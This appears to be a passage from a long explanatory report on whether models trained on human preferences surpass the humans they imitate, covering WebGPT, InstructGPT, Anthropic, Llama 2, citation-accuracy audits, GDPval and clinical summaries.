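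- selected answers against imitation: log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75
- selected answers against demonstrators: log(0.56/0.44) = 0.24
- imitation against demonstrators: 0.24 − 0.75 = −0.51, which is a win rate of about 37%

The 37% is an inference that holds only if preferences are consistent across pairs, so that leads on this scale add up. Small errors in the inputs change it only slightly. If the true figure against the demonstrators were 53% or 59% instead of 56%, the estimate would be 35% or 40%.

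Nakano and colleagues took the 56% as evidence that human feedback is essential, since a model that only imitates people should not be expected to beat them. They added that imitation alone might still pass 50% "by producing a less noisy policy", averaging out individual slips as in the chess experiments. If the estimate of 37% is about right, imitation alone did not pass 50% here. A demonstration of web research is a long chain of searches and clicks, and the model may have lost more by imitating the chain imperfectly than it gained by avoiding individual slips.

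The project's figures also allow a rough estimate of whether the hours spent on comparisons would have helped as much if spent on demonstrations, a question the Reddit summaries left open. About 3,600 hours would have produced some 14,400 more demonstrations, or 20,600 in all. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the model's score by about 0.13 points, as judged by a separate reward model. At that rate, the extra demonstrations would have added about 0.22 points and raised imitation from 37% to about 43% against the demonstrators, still short of the 56%. This calculation extends the measured trend well beyond the data and leaves out the extra computation that selection needs for every answer.

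Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less. Raters preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the imitation-trained model 58% of the time, which by the same arithmetic implies about 45% against the demonstrators. Nakano and colleagues suggest that selection did better partly because it lets the system visit many more websites and judge afterwards which were useful. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers produced by imitation and selection, so its weaknesses may have been easier to exploit through reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over selection alone.

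The researchers stress that they tuned the imitation-trained model carefully, mainly by adjusting how long it trained and its sampling temperature. This closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. Without this tuning, they could easily have credited human feedback with an improvement that better settings would also have produced.

### The larger win over Reddit

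Raters also preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. An earlier system by other researchers had been preferred 23% of the time over the same kind of answers. For the WebGPT comparison, the team removed the citations from its answers and hired new raters. Short instructions told them to compare accuracy, clarity and usefulness, and to check doubtful claims with a search engine.

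Nakano and colleagues regard the 69% as weaker evidence than the 56%, for four reasons:

- Neither answer came with sources, which makes accuracy hard to judge.
- Short instructions leave it unclear what raters based their choices on.
- WebGPT doesn't write like a Reddit user, so raters could often have told the two apart. Some Reddit answers also relied on links that raters were told not to open.
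- People on the forum want original, simplified explanations, which the raters were not asked to look for, and many questions attract only a few low-effort answers.

The Reddit answers used for comparison could be poor. One question, which the researchers picked at random, asked why certain words count as "bad" and unfit for social settings. The top Reddit answer recommended a podcast about swearing and said nothing else of substance. WebGPT wrote that each word has its own history, that bad words tend to concern bodily functions or insult groups of people, and that people use them when emotions run high. It took all of this from one Vermont Public Radio page.

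The demonstrator's answer to the same question was more ambitious and less tidy. It covered obscenity law and the history of two racist terms, but hardly touched ordinary swearing. It also repeated Dictionary.com's claim that comparisons of Black people to apes go back "hundreds of centuries", which is several times longer than written history. Under the project's rules, a claim counts as supported if a reliable source backs it, so a rater who trusted Dictionary.com would have had no reason to object.

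### How accurate the answers were

According to OpenAI, the best model's answers were about as factually accurate as the demonstrators' on the kind of question it had trained on. Its lead therefore came from something else that raters valued, perhaps fuller or clearer answers. Raters judged accuracy by checking whether the sources supported a claim, and were not required to find out whether it was true.

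That kind of check misses small errors. Nakano and colleagues believe that WebGPT fabricates less than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot. WebGPT's fabrications were usually mistakes in paraphrasing a source or combining several, and a sentence with such a mistake still resembles the passage it cites.

TruthfulQA is a set of short questions written to catch people who hold a common misconception. Human raters scored WebGPT's answers for truth rather than preference. The answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 on both counts but worse than humans. GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged caution, replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, which counts as true but uninformative. WebGPT almost always tried to answer, and sometimes relied on a bad source.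 For example, when asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

The researchers tested WebGPT on TriviaQA, which has an answer key. They trained a copy of GPT-3 to extract short answers from the long ones written by WebGPT's imitation-trained version. This copy was 69.5% accurate, compared with 58.7% for a copy that answered without WebGPT's help. Browsing supplied knowledge that GPT-3 lacked or could not recall. But the test didn't use the reward model, so we can't tell from it whether training on people's choices made the answers more correct.

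### Why citations help raters

Nakano and colleagues required citations so that raters could check whether a passage contains a claim. Many more people can do this than can say offhand whether a claim about tax law or cell biology is true. Clear instructions are also easier to write for this task, which should make raters agree more often and so make each comparison more useful for training. Readers can check the finished answer in the same way.

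The weakness is that the model chooses what the rater sees. A rater who spends ten minutes comparing two answers reads the passages they quote but rarely the pages that contradict them. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure rewards a model for picking sources that raters will find convincing, even if those sources don't fairly represent the evidence. Best-of-64 selection could make this worse. If one browsing session in 20 ended with a persuasive but misleading source, a set of 64 would include at least one such session 96% of the time, and the reward model would have to reject it.

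OpenAI expects that a sufficiently capable model would choose its sources in this way, and reported early signs of it in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. The researchers wrote three questions about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions: one skeptical, one neutral and one that assumed the false belief, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" WebGPT seemed to answer inaccurately more often when the question assumed the false belief, although the sample was too small to be sure. If so, people who already believe a conspiracy theory would more often receive wrong answers with references attached. The researchers also worried that citations make answers look more authoritative, so that people rely on them too much. They proposed training models to search for evidence on both sides of a claim, as in a debate.

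### Citation accuracy in current research tools

Web search with citations is now a standard feature of AI products, and several teams have checked whether the cited pages support what the products write. WashU (2026) describes an audit of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above some search results, based on 55,393 searches in March and April 2026. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report.

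Two earlier tests covered similar tools. Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues (2025) audited AI search engines and deep research agents in *DeepTRACE*. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) consists of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes its citation results.

| Test | Systems | Share of claims or citations that held up |
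|---|---|---|
| WashU | Google AI Overviews | About 89% |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | Research tools of 2025 | 78% to 94% |
| Seo and colleagues | Ten models with web search | 69% overall, 55% to 88% by model |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 39% to 77% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | AI search engines and research agents | 40% to 80% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in method. Short summaries of trending topics are easier to get right than long reports. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and counted a claim as a failure if the judge was uncertain, so their figures are probably somewhat low. Seo and colleagues could examine only the pages they managed to download, which covered 63% of the citations. Both teams used a language model to judge support and checked its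 judgments against people's. The tested models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

In the reports that Onweller and colleagues examined, at least 94% of the links from the 11 major models worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, so a reader who clicked a link and skimmed the page would usually have missed the errors. Allowing the models to do more research made the errors more common. When Onweller and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 only two searches or other actions, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims, but when they allowed 150, the share fell to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%.

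Seo and colleagues found that GPT-5 chose suitable sources more often than Claude Haiku but also misrepresented them more often. Only 8% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable kinds of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question, but it misrepresented the cited page 42% of the time. Claude Haiku cited unsuitable sources 30% of the time and misrepresented the page 12% of the time. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that the tools often gave one-sided, highly confident answers to questions on which people disagree, which resembles the selective use of evidence that worried the WebGPT team. These products combine many kinds of training with separate search systems, so the audits can't show that training on human preferences caused these problems.

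Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where errors arise in three open-source research systems, each of which divides the work among several language-model agents. Components that summarized one document at a time made few mistakes, and most of the others made many. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that assembles the final report introduced 85% of the report's errors. About 31% of that component's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. WebGPT also tended to make errors when it paraphrased or combined sources.

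### Do people reward citations that don't support the text?

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from members of the public who asked a question and chose between the answers of two anonymous models with web search. Answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear association with winning. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may also have been better in ways that the analysis missed.

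Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that researchers judging answers in science behave differently. They analyzed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers had made between answers with citations, and separated the effect of the citations from that of length and content. An answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win for each standard deviation by which its citations outnumbered its rival's. An answer that drew more evenly on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. The pattern was the same in a set of 169 choices by doctoral-level annotators, where mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list also counted against an answer.

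The judges in both datasets could open the sources and knew the field better than a typical member of the public, which might explain why a large number of references did not impress them. But Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the cited papers supported the claims, so their result doesn't show that experts catch unsupported claims.

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and Hou and colleagues tested four such models on the same pairs. The models could not open the sources, but they favored answers with a wider range of sources by 5 to 8 points per standard deviation, a stronger preference than the researchers had shown.

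## Instruction-following assistants against hired writers

Researchers who tested summaries could take reference texts from news sites and Reddit, but a general assistant has to answer whatever its users type, so researchers usually have to pay people to write the reference replies. InstructGPT is the best-known early assistant trained on human preferences, but its developers reported no test against the contractors who wrote its demonstrations. Anthropic tested its assistants against hired writers in 2022, and crowdworkers preferred the models' replies by a small margin.

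### What InstructGPT beat

The most often quoted result from the InstructGPT paper is InstructGPT's 85% win rate (±3 points) against GPT-3, the pretrained model that Ouyang and colleagues started from. Pretrained models often continue a request instead of carrying it out, so two of the researchers competed to find the best passage to put before each request to make GPT-3 follow instructions more often. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 with this help was 71%.

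Most of the InstructGPT paper's preference results use as their baseline a 175-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the contractors' demonstrations. Raters preferred InstructGPT to this model 73% of the time. The paper reports no comparison in which raters judged InstructGPT's replies against the contractors' own.

If preferences are consistent across pairs, InstructGPT would have beaten the contractors as long as the imitation-trained model won more than about 27% of its comparisons with them. WebGPT's imitation-trained version won an estimated 37%, so InstructGPT would plausibly have won.

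Such arithmetic is rough, though, as two other comparisons in the same paper show. The team also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. These versions won 30% and 27% of their comparisons with the imitation-trained model. Combining those figures with InstructGPT's 73% gives predicted win rates of 87% and 88% for InstructGPT against them. The measured rates were 78% and 79%, so InstructGPT's lead was smaller than the separate comparisons implied. If the same was true of WebGPT, its imitation-trained version would have won only about 29% of the time against its demonstrators.

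### What the contractors wrote

The demonstrations were mostly short, with a median length of 18 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 39 for customers' requests. Contractors also wrote fewer separate demonstrations than the total of about 13,000 suggests. They often wrote one instruction with several example questions and answers, and the researchers made several training items from it by varying which examples appeared.

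OpenAI had tested the contractors' writing before hiring them, but only on sensitive requests where a good reply needs nuance, and it looked for an average score of about 6 out of 7. The contractors were also told to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Including the existing demonstrations in those evaluations would therefore have meant judging them by a standard their writers had not been given.

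The paper prints five contractor demonstrations, chosen from 15 to show a range of tasks, beside InstructGPT's replies. Nobody rated them for publication, but the contractor clearly did better on at least two. One prompt asked for a shopping list for a stuffed zucchini recipe. The contractor listed the nine ingredients but left the first letter off "zucchini". InstructGPT opened with a baking instruction, added quantities not in the recipe, such as eight ounces of mushrooms, and listed cheese twice.

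Another prompt asked for one positive and one negative trend in a news story about American jobs. The contractor wrote that the jobless rate had fallen from 15% to 8.4% and that weekly claims had risen from 860,000 to 870,000. The earlier claims figure should have been 866,000. InstructGPT wrote that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, but the story said the pace of gains had slowed.

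The contractor did worse on a question about why stress causes a lump in the chest. In the demonstration, the contractor wrote that the vagus nerve tells the organs to pump blood faster, but that nerve slows the heart. InstructGPT made no such mistake but explained very little. It wrote that "a variety of factors" might contribute and that stress was probably the most important.

Ouyang and colleagues noticed this vagueness elsewhere. They asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and its answer began with the claim that nobody could accurately predict the result. They suspect they caused this by telling raters to reward replies that admit uncertainty. A contractor writing a demonstration would probably have said that the pumpkin bursts.

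### Anthropic's test against professional writers

For their test, Bai and colleagues hired writers on Upwork who had good reviews and a record of successful writing work. They showed the writers examples and asked them to write both sides of nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant.

The researchers removed the last reply from each conversation and had two of their models write it instead. One was trained on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness, the other on comparisons of helpfulness alone. Neither was first trained to imitate people's demonstrations, so the test shows that training on comparisons could bring a model to the level of hired writers without that step. In the WebGPT test, by contrast, a model surpassed people it had copied.

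Crowdworkers ranked the writer's reply and one reply from each model. They preferred the helpful-and-harmless model's reply to the writer's 56% of the time (about 57% in the paper's introduction) and the helpful-only model's reply 51% of the time, which is close to a tie.

Bai and colleagues place all their models on a single Elo scale, but they draw the writers as a wide band instead of a line. The helpful-and-harmless model's 56% win rate against the writers puts the writers 42 points below that model, while the helpful-only model's 51% win rate puts them 7 points below the helpful-only model. Both can be true only if the helpful-and-harmless model is 35 points stronger than the helpful-only model, which doesn't fit the ranking from the crowdworkers' ordinary conversations. The researchers trusted that ranking and left the writers' position uncertain.

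Their explanation is that the writers' questions differed from those crowdworkers usually ask. The writers had been asked for exemplary conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, so their questions may have suited the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is a guess that the paper does not test.

The questions probably affected the comparison between models and writers too. Writers who invent their own questions can choose ones they know how to answer, which should help them. But the questions that come to mind easily tend to be common and open-ended, and a model's pretraining data contains a great deal about those. Bai and colleagues call many of them "softball questions" and doubt that people would get much practical value from asking an assistant for that kind of help.

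The researchers had spent up to hundreds of hours with the models and thought they could write many questions that people would answer better than the models. When they asked their model whether five is greater than seven, it answered yes. When they pointed out that seven is five plus two, it replied that this was true of addition but did not apply to the two numbers "in isolation". They expected the models to fall significantly short of a sophisticated human assistant, even one without internet access.

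### A typical reply instead of a random one

For each model's reply, the researchers generated 17 candidates, ranked them with the reward model, and used the middle one to avoid picking flattering examples. WebGPT's method, by contrast, kept the best of 64.

The middle reply is still better than a random one because it is almost never a failure. Suppose a model gives a bad reply one time in ten and the reward model ranks all the bad replies at the bottom. The middle of 17 replies is then bad only about once in 90,000 questions. The writers' replies had no such filter. A user who asks once gets a random reply. If bad replies always lost and the others won 56% of the time, a random reply would win about 50% of the time. Nobody reported how often these models failed, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

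### Three of the questions

The published examples show why crowdworkers' choices were so evenly divided. One user asked for corrections to a short text about buying water, "banananas", eggs and milk. The writer and the model returned the same corrected text, and the model then added an explanation, which included a misspelling of "shop" that the user had not made.

Another user asked how fracking works and whether it is bad for the environment. The writer began, "I don't know exactly how it works", then said that 16% of fracking operations had led to oil spills and other accidents. The model explained that fracking means injecting water and chemicals at high pressure to release oil, then described the environmental objections to it and the jobs it creates. Bai and colleagues thought that the writer's statistic was arguably misleading and that the model's reply may simply have been better.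 A professional asked for an ideal reply could have looked up how fracking works.

The third user asked for the etymology of the word "gaol". The writer traced it to the Medieval Latin "gabiola" and the Old French "gayole". The model gave the forms "gaolium" and "gaolie", and wrote that people still occasionally use the word for low-security prisons. Its reply was shorter, equally confident and wrong in small ways that most readers would miss without a reference book. Bai and colleagues took this to illustrate the limits of training on people's choices. Once errors become too subtle for raters to penalize, training no longer discourages them.

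### Why Meta shifted to comparisons

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta built a family of chat models. Meta paid people to write 27,540 demonstrations, each consisting of a request and a reply. The researchers compared 180 of these with replies from the model trained to imitate them. To their surprise, the model's replies were often as good as the people's, so they stopped collecting demonstrations and put more effort into collecting comparisons, in which people chose the better of two model replies. By the end they had more than 1.4 million comparisons, about 50 for every demonstration.

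The researchers made this check themselves and gave no win rate, so it is weaker evidence than a blind test. It does suggest that the model roughly matched its annotators through imitation alone, before any preference training.

*Llama 2* also offers a reason why comparisons helped. Even skilled annotators write unevenly, and a model that imitates them learns their worst replies along with their best. People are "arguably" more consistent when they compare two replies than when they write one. A reward model trained on their choices quickly learns to give bad replies low scores, and preference training removes them. The model can also try ways of writing that even the best annotators would not have found, and people can still recognize that the result is better, even if they couldn't have written it themselves.

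The first part of this explanation fits the evidence from Anthropic, since removing rare bad replies is an improvement that a typical example won't show. But Meta's researchers did not measure whether people were more consistent as judges than as writers, and their other results show that the comparisons were noisy too. Annotators marked how much better the chosen reply was, and the researchers tested how often the finished reward model picked the same reply.

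| Annotator's verdict on the chosen reply | Agreement of the helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 81% |
| Better | 68% |
| Slightly better | 61% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55% |
| All comparisons | 63% |

Even after training on more than a million comparisons, the model did little better than chance on close pairs. This is partly the model's error and partly disagreement among people, who also agreed less often on close pairs. Comparisons were reliable mainly for telling a good reply from a poor one, which is what removing the worst replies requires. Finding a reply better than any annotator could write requires telling two good replies apart, and the table gives much less evidence that comparisons can do that.

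*Llama 2* also claims that a model trained by imitation can't exceed its most skilled annotators. That is too strong as a general rule, since the chess models trained on weak players' games played better than those players. The paper credits preference training for language models outperforming human annotators at some tasks, but one of the two studies it cites compared ChatGPT with crowdworkers at labeling texts, not writing them.

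Training a model on its own selected replies can also weaken some of its abilities. For several versions of a model, Meta's researchers used best-of-n selection and trained each new version to imitate the selected replies. Version 3 learned only from version 2's replies and became worse at finding rhymes for poems. The problem went away when the researchers added the best replies from earlier versions.

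### Were the demonstrations just poor?

A rival explanation is that comparisons look powerful because developers set them against mediocre demonstrations. Meta's experience gives this some support. Its researchers got notably better results when they replaced millions of examples from other datasets with several thousand they had commissioned, and they found that demonstrations from different vendors could lead to markedly different models.

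*LIMA* (2023) trained a strong pretrained model to imitate 1,000 carefully chosen examples and reported "remarkable, competitive results" on a wide range of requests. This fits the results for news summaries, where most of the ability also seemed to come from pretraining.

The researchers describe two limits. Constructing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is difficult to scale up. The model was also less robust than commercial ones, because an unlucky sample or a hostile request often led to a weak reply. *Llama 2* says that comparisons fix this weakness. Careful demonstrations can therefore greatly improve the typical reply and still leave bad ones that preference training would remove. A test of typical replies, such as Anthropic's, would hardly show the difference.

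The direct test of the rival explanation is to have the same judges write the demonstrations and make the comparisons. The Reddit team considered a similar baseline but found it too expensive. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) could afford it because they used language models in place of people.

At the time, developers of open models often trained them first on replies written by GPT-3.5 and then on comparisons made by GPT-4, a stronger model. The second step improved the models greatly, and people credited the use of comparisons. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the improvement came from using GPT-4, and that training on GPT-4's replies would have worked as well.

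They took one set of requests and several pretrained models, and trained each model in three ways:

- on GPT-3.5's replies to all the requests
- on GPT-3.5's replies to 10% of the requests, followed by training on GPT-4's choices for the other 90%
- on GPT-4's own replies to all the requests

The second approach used direct preference optimization, with GPT-4 comparing a reply from the teacher, GPT-3.5, to one from the model in training. The researchers chose these pairs because they produced better models than pairs of replies from the model in training, so this was a favorable test of training on comparisons.

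GPT-4 then judged each finished model's replies to 805 instructions against those of an instruction-trained GPT-3. Training on GPT-4's choices improved the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 for every pretrained model except the 7-billion-parameter Llama. But imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for all of them. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4 in these roles. Training on GPT-4's choices after imitating GPT-4 made no significant further difference.

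The evaluation is weakened by having the same model write the demonstrations, make the comparisons and judge the results. The researchers wanted training and testing to use the same standard, but a judge may favor replies in its own style, which imitation copies directly. People did not judge any of these results, so they don't show that users would have liked the two kinds of model equally.

### Does the result carry over to people?

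Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback, because people usually find it easier to compare two replies than to write one. A language model, by contrast, can write a reply for about the same price as judging a pair, or less, since judging requires reading both replies. The researchers also cite evidence that language models are often better at writing answers than at judging them.

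Their two conditions for a large gain from comparisons still help in interpreting the human studies. The conditions are a strong pretrained model and a gap in ability between the people who wrote the demonstrations and those who made the comparisons. The Reddit project had such a gap between its casual posters and its trained raters, which probably explains some of its gain over imitation.

InstructGPT had no gap between writers and raters, because the same contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs. Its 73% win rate over a model trained only to imitate the demonstrations is therefore better evidence that training on comparisons adds something that training on the same people's writing does not. The evidence is still limited because the rankings were extra work on top of the demonstrations, and the two kinds of data covered different requests.

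| InstructGPT training data | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 |

The main evaluation used customers' requests. Only 11% of the demonstrations answered such requests, compared with 80% of the rankings, and the reinforcement learning stage used only customers' requests. The imitation-trained model therefore had much less training on the kind of request in the test. It might have lost by less with more of these demonstrations, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

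### Models take over the writing

Meta's decision to stop at 27,540 demonstrations was part of a wider move from human-written demonstrations to model-written ones. Meta trained its model to imitate the model's own highest-scoring replies, and people's choices determined which replies scored highest. It selected replies only from its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models to imitate them. By February 2024, training open models on replies written by a stronger model was widespread, according to Sharma and colleagues. They attribute this to the cost of hiring people and to how often people disagree.

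Training still includes a stage of imitation, but people need not write the replies that the model imitates. People can also contribute in ways that fall between writing replies and choosing among them. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues suggested that contractors could edit a model's replies or write criticisms of them, which would use the contractors' knowledge without requiring them to write whole replies.

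It is harder to say whether a model has surpassed its human demonstrators when it learned by imitating another model's best replies, because it may have had none for the task. Developers can measure progress by comparing each version with the last. To compare a model with people, someone then has to commission reference texts, as OpenAI did when it had physicians write answers to medical questions.

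## Professional work and fiction judged by experts

Most raters in the tests so far were contractors or crowdworkers with no special skill at the task. Since 2023, researchers have also asked physicians, accountants, trained fiction writers and other specialists to compare models' work with their peers' work. These specialists can do the task well themselves, so a text that only looks competent should impress them less.

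As with the translation systems, developers had trained these models by several methods, and some researchers then added worked examples or further imitation training. Wins in these tests therefore can't be credited to training on human preferences alone.

### Work products from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, compares models' work with that of experienced professionals. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, chosen because they pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of work on a computer.

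Professionals in those occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal document. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives the example of an accounting task about the profits and losses of a music tour. The tasks took professionals about seven hours on average.

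OpenAI had other experts from the same occupation grade a subset of 220 tasks. They saw the request, the files and the unlabeled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. A comparison took them more than an hour. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model.

The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes gave its own name. Like Anthropic's hired writers, the professionals also had the advantage of setting the tasks themselves and knowing what a good result required.

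Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 paper. Experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. It did especially well on layout and other visual qualities, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. In the paper's cost analysis, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 12.5%.

Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% counts ties as wins, so two equally good workers would each score above 50% if graders called any ties. If graders call a share t of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, each side scores (1 + t)/2, or 60% when a fifth are ties. The model was therefore further below parity than its score suggests. Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes GDPval results, reports outright wins separately from wins plus ties and shows wins alone by default.

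### Scores in 2026

Later models scored far higher. OpenAI's April 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, also includes results for competitors' models.

| Model | Wins or ties against the professional |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, in the 2025 paper | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

Graders preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's in only 15.1% of comparisons. The remaining 84.9% combines wins and ties, so the score does not show how often graders preferred the model's work. Small gaps between models also mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version OpenAI describes as better at demanding work, scored 82.3%, below the standard version.

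Expert graders are slow and expensive, so much of the testing since then relies on language models as judges. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the 220 public tasks. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, a panel of three language models judges *GDPval-AA v2*, and the June 2026 edition placed professionals' work at about 1,000 Elo points. The later edition described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* instead fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600.

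In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, which means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5, so it may have done less work on each deliverable.

Model judges agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another, but the evidence is thin. On GDPval, two human experts agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's own automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. In *Joules-to-GDP*, a small Gemini model judged the deliverables and matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. If the experts found that the tested model won or tied in most of the 32, a judge that always gave that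 verdict could have matched them as often.

### Formatting, full briefs and severe errors

According to the experts' written reasons, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what the researchers called egregious formatting errors.

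OpenAI then gave GPT-5 a longer prompt with instructions to convert its files to images and inspect them. The black squares disappeared, the share of badly formatted PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of the early gap between models and professionals therefore came from how the files looked, and later gains may come partly from fixing such faults rather than from better analysis.

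To see how far GPT-5's losing deliverables fell short, the team had more experts rate them. The most common rating was usable but weaker than the professional's work. In about 29% of the ratings, experts judged the work unfit for use, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, they judged the model's work better than the professional's, which fits how often experts disagreed.

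If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, roughly one in six of its deliverables was unfit for use and nearly 2% were dangerous. The exercise covered only GPT-5's losses, so it doesn't show how often professionals' deliverables would have been judged the same way. A win rate counts a slightly worse deliverable the same as a dangerous one, but an employer might rather accept a hundred slightly dull reports than one that recommends fraud.

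GDPval gives the model everything it needs to know at the start, whereas in most jobs people have to work out what the task is, ask colleagues and revise. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

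Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that GDPval is out of date because OpenAI designed it before models could work independently for long periods. SemiAnalysis, the research firm they write for, built GDPx as a rival benchmark. The best model scored 12% on GDPx in early November 2026, and nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first.

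The 12% and the 84.9% are compatible because a model can match most professionals on a typical assignment and still fail at the most difficult work in the field. GDPx measures the share of deliberately hard tasks a model can solve, and GDPval measures how often graders rate its work on an ordinary task as at least equal to the professional's.

### Judging took a quarter of the time

GDPval also offers a rare measurement of how much easier it is for experts to judge work than to produce it. On the 220 tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to produce a deliverable, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess the model's. The difference determines whether using a model saves time. If a professional asks the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task when it falls short, the expected time is

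T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time for review, H is the time the professional needs alone and w is the model's win rate. Ignoring M, which is a few minutes, the model saves time only if w is greater than R/H, or about 27%. GPT-4o was below that threshold, and using it would have made professionals slower. GPT-5 would have made them 1.12 times as fast.

At a win rate of 85%, the same formula gives a speedup of about 2.3 times. Even a model that never failed could not exceed 3.7 times, because someone would still have to spend 109 minutes checking its work. These estimates assume that review time stays the same and that a tie counts as good enough.

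Quick judgments may be unreliable. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's researchers did on Reddit summaries (73%), although GDPval's tasks are much harder to assess. The experts also saw a professional's version beside the model's, which makes omissions easier to spot than when a manager has only the model's report.

### Clinical summaries

Physicians often summarize documents, and an error can harm a patient. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden et al., 2023) tested eight models on this task. The best performer was GPT-4, with as many similar cases and expert summaries as would fit in its prompt and no further training on them.

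Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries with experts' summaries, without knowing which was which. Five radiologists judged summaries of radiology reports, and five hospital physicians judged condensed patient questions and lists of medical problems drawn from hospital notes. Each physician reviewed 100 cases per task and judged which summary was more complete, which contained less false information and which was more concise.

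Across all three questions combined, the physicians preferred the model's summary 36% of the time and the expert's 19%, and rated the two as equivalent 45% of the time. The model's win rate is 58.5% if ties count as half wins, 65% if they are left out, and 81% if they count as successes, as in GDPval. Length doesn't explain the result, since the two sets of summaries were about equally long. The physicians found the model's summaries more concise on every task except radiology reports.

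The researchers also counted false statements in both sets of summaries, a comparison that is missing for GDPval.

| Kind of false information | GPT-4's summaries | Experts' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading of an ambiguous passage | 6% | 9% |
| Fact from the source changed to a wrong one | 2% | 4% |
| Invented information | 5% | 12% |

One expert confused left and right in a radiology summary, while GPT-4's summary had them correct. In another case, a reader assumed that the model had invented a urinary tract infection, but the expert had made it up. GPT-4 also made mistakes, such as listing eosinophilia, a raised count of one type of white blood cell, for a patient who didn't have it.

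When one summary was clearly more complete or correct, physicians also rated the harm that could result if a hospital used the worse one. Over all cases, the experts' summaries scored 22% for the extent of possible harm and 14% for its likelihood, compared with 16% and 12% for the model's.

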